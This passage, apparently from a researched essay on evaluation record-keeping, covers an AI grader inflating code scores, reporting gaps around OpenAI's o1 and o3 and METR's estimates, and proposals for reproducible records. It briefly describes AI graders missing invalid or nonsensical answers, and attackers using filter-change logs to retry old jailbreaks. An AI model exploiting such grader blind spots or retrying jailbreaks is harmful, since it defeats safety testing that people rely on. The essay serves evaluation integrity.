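The scores stayed high partly because the grader approved about 60% of the invalid answers and partly because a single approval in 32 attempts was enough. With 128 attempts, the grader scored the original model at 97.15% and the version trained with a model's approval at 96.44%. When Fetanat ran the code against tests, the scores were 44.18% and 28.27%. Scores from a smaller grader in the same family did fall, by about 16 points between the two runs, so the problem isn't the same for every grader.

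Fetanat could discover the change because the first run's answers still existed and their syntax was easy to check. But the records had no checksums for the model files and no details of the template that formats the prompts, so the cause remains unknown. The files might have been corrupted, or the second run might have loaded them wrongly. The first run's verdicts on individual problems were also missing, which left a wide margin of error around the 3-point drop.

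Fetanat recommends saving the answers, the grader's inputs and verdicts, the settings, and checksums of the model files. Fetanat's own public release has the analysis scripts and summary tables but not the raw answers, so outsiders can't recompute the results from it.

This was one incident with code rather than a safety test, but many safety scores also depend on a model to grade answers. A damaged model that responded to harmful requests with nonsense might well get an excellent refusal rate, and only someone who read the answers would notice.

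### Would records have helped with o1, o3 and METR?

The table below assumes that someone had filled in a record like the one above for each result, truthfully and on time.

| Fault | Effect of a complete record |
|---|---|
| OpenAI didn't mention that it had run o1's dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint | Prevented |
| That checkpoint probably followed instructions less well than the released o1 | Exposed |
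| People could take the scores of o3-preview for those of the later o3 | Prevented |
| Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the released o3 scored lower | Missed |
| "TH1.1" refers to METR's estimates both before and after the March correction | Prevented |
| METR's formula made recent time horizons too long | Missed, but easier to repair |
| Writers kept quoting 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed |

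For o1, the field for the exact model version would have shown that there were two checkpoints, but it would not have produced new test results for the released one. Abraham and Bucknall's triggers wouldn't have required new test results either, since they apply to changes after release. The triggers might have applied to the improved o1 of December 17, 2024, which is probably the model behind the API name `o1-2024-12-17`. That name matches neither checkpoint in the system card.

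Someone also has to fill in the field correctly, and even OpenAI's corrected card appears to name the wrong model in one place. A harness that automatically copied the model's name into the record would be less likely to make this mistake than a person editing a long report.

For o3, the preview's answers to individual puzzles would have been more useful than the version name. Anyone could then have compared the preview with the released o3 on the 37 puzzles that the released model finished at its highest setting. The comparison wouldn't have shown why the two models differed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

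METR already did much of what a record requires, and others could recalculate the horizons from its public data. The rule against editing accepted records would also have required METR to issue the March estimates as new records linked to the old ones. "TH1.1" alone would then no longer have been enough to identify an estimate.

No field in such a record would have revealed that the penalty in METR's formula was too strong, because a record can accurately describe a mistaken method. A record also cannot correct an already published article, though a link from the article to the record would have given careful readers a way to find the 12-hour figure.

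### Objections

Publishing test questions helps developers train on them, intentionally or not. Storing individual answers carries this risk, but testers can limit it. Batzner and colleagues' format makes the file of answers optional and allows a record to refer to a private dataset. The maintainer of a secret test could keep the file private and publish only its checksum, so that an auditor who later received the file could confirm that nobody had altered it. The maintainer could also publish which numbered questions each model got right, without their text, so that others could recompute the scores if a faulty question were removed.

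Some transcripts are dangerous to publish, such as those in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more harmful. Attackers could also use a detailed log of filter changes to learn when to retry an old jailbreak. Companies can reasonably withhold this material and still publish the date and type of a change. An outside evaluator could read the full transcripts and state whether the redactions affect the conclusions, as METR did in its report on the agents that companies use internally. The public would then have to trust the evaluator, but would no longer depend on the company alone.

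The work of keeping these records is a bigger obstacle than it may seem. Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have rarely adopted documentation that requires them to fill in new forms, and their own empty maintenance field is an example. The best solution is to automate as much as possible. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for the logs of three common harnesses, including Inspect, which METR now uses. Software can also check whether authors have named a fixed model version. Mahmoudi and colleagues checked 23 of their tool's warnings about this by hand and found that 22 were correct.

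Good records could also save researchers from repeating tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs in their database with a mid-priced model and an AI grader would cost about $221,000. The estimate rests on rough assumptions, such as 1,000 short questions per test, and falls to about $4,000 with a very cheap model and no grader. Long tests of AI agents would cost much more, so reusable records are most valuable for those results.

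Dong and colleagues worry that reviewers might use the cost field against groups with little money, or demand that those groups repeat a study on an expensive model. They therefore want reviewers to treat the checklist as a reporting requirement and not as a reason to reject a paper.

Providers may refuse to reveal which version they serve. Replicate labels each deployment with a unique hash, and a hash doesn't reveal the weights. A closed provider could publish one hash for the weights and another for the system prompt and filters, and update them with every change. Outsiders would then at least know when something had changed, provided the company was honest. Confirming that the server runs the labelled version would take an inspection, and authors and database maintainers can't insist on one. Regulators, or large customers through their contracts, are better placed to do so.

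A record also doesn't keep a retired model available. Researchers can re-score the model's saved answers, but they can't test whether a differently worded request would have got past its safeguards. Testing an open-weight substitute can show whether the request works on that model, but not whether it would have worked on the retired one.

Records therefore help most if researchers make them while the model is still running. OpenAI has scheduled the April 2025 snapshot of o3 for shutdown on December 11, 2026. Until then, anyone with API access can send it the public ARC-AGI puzzles and save the answers.
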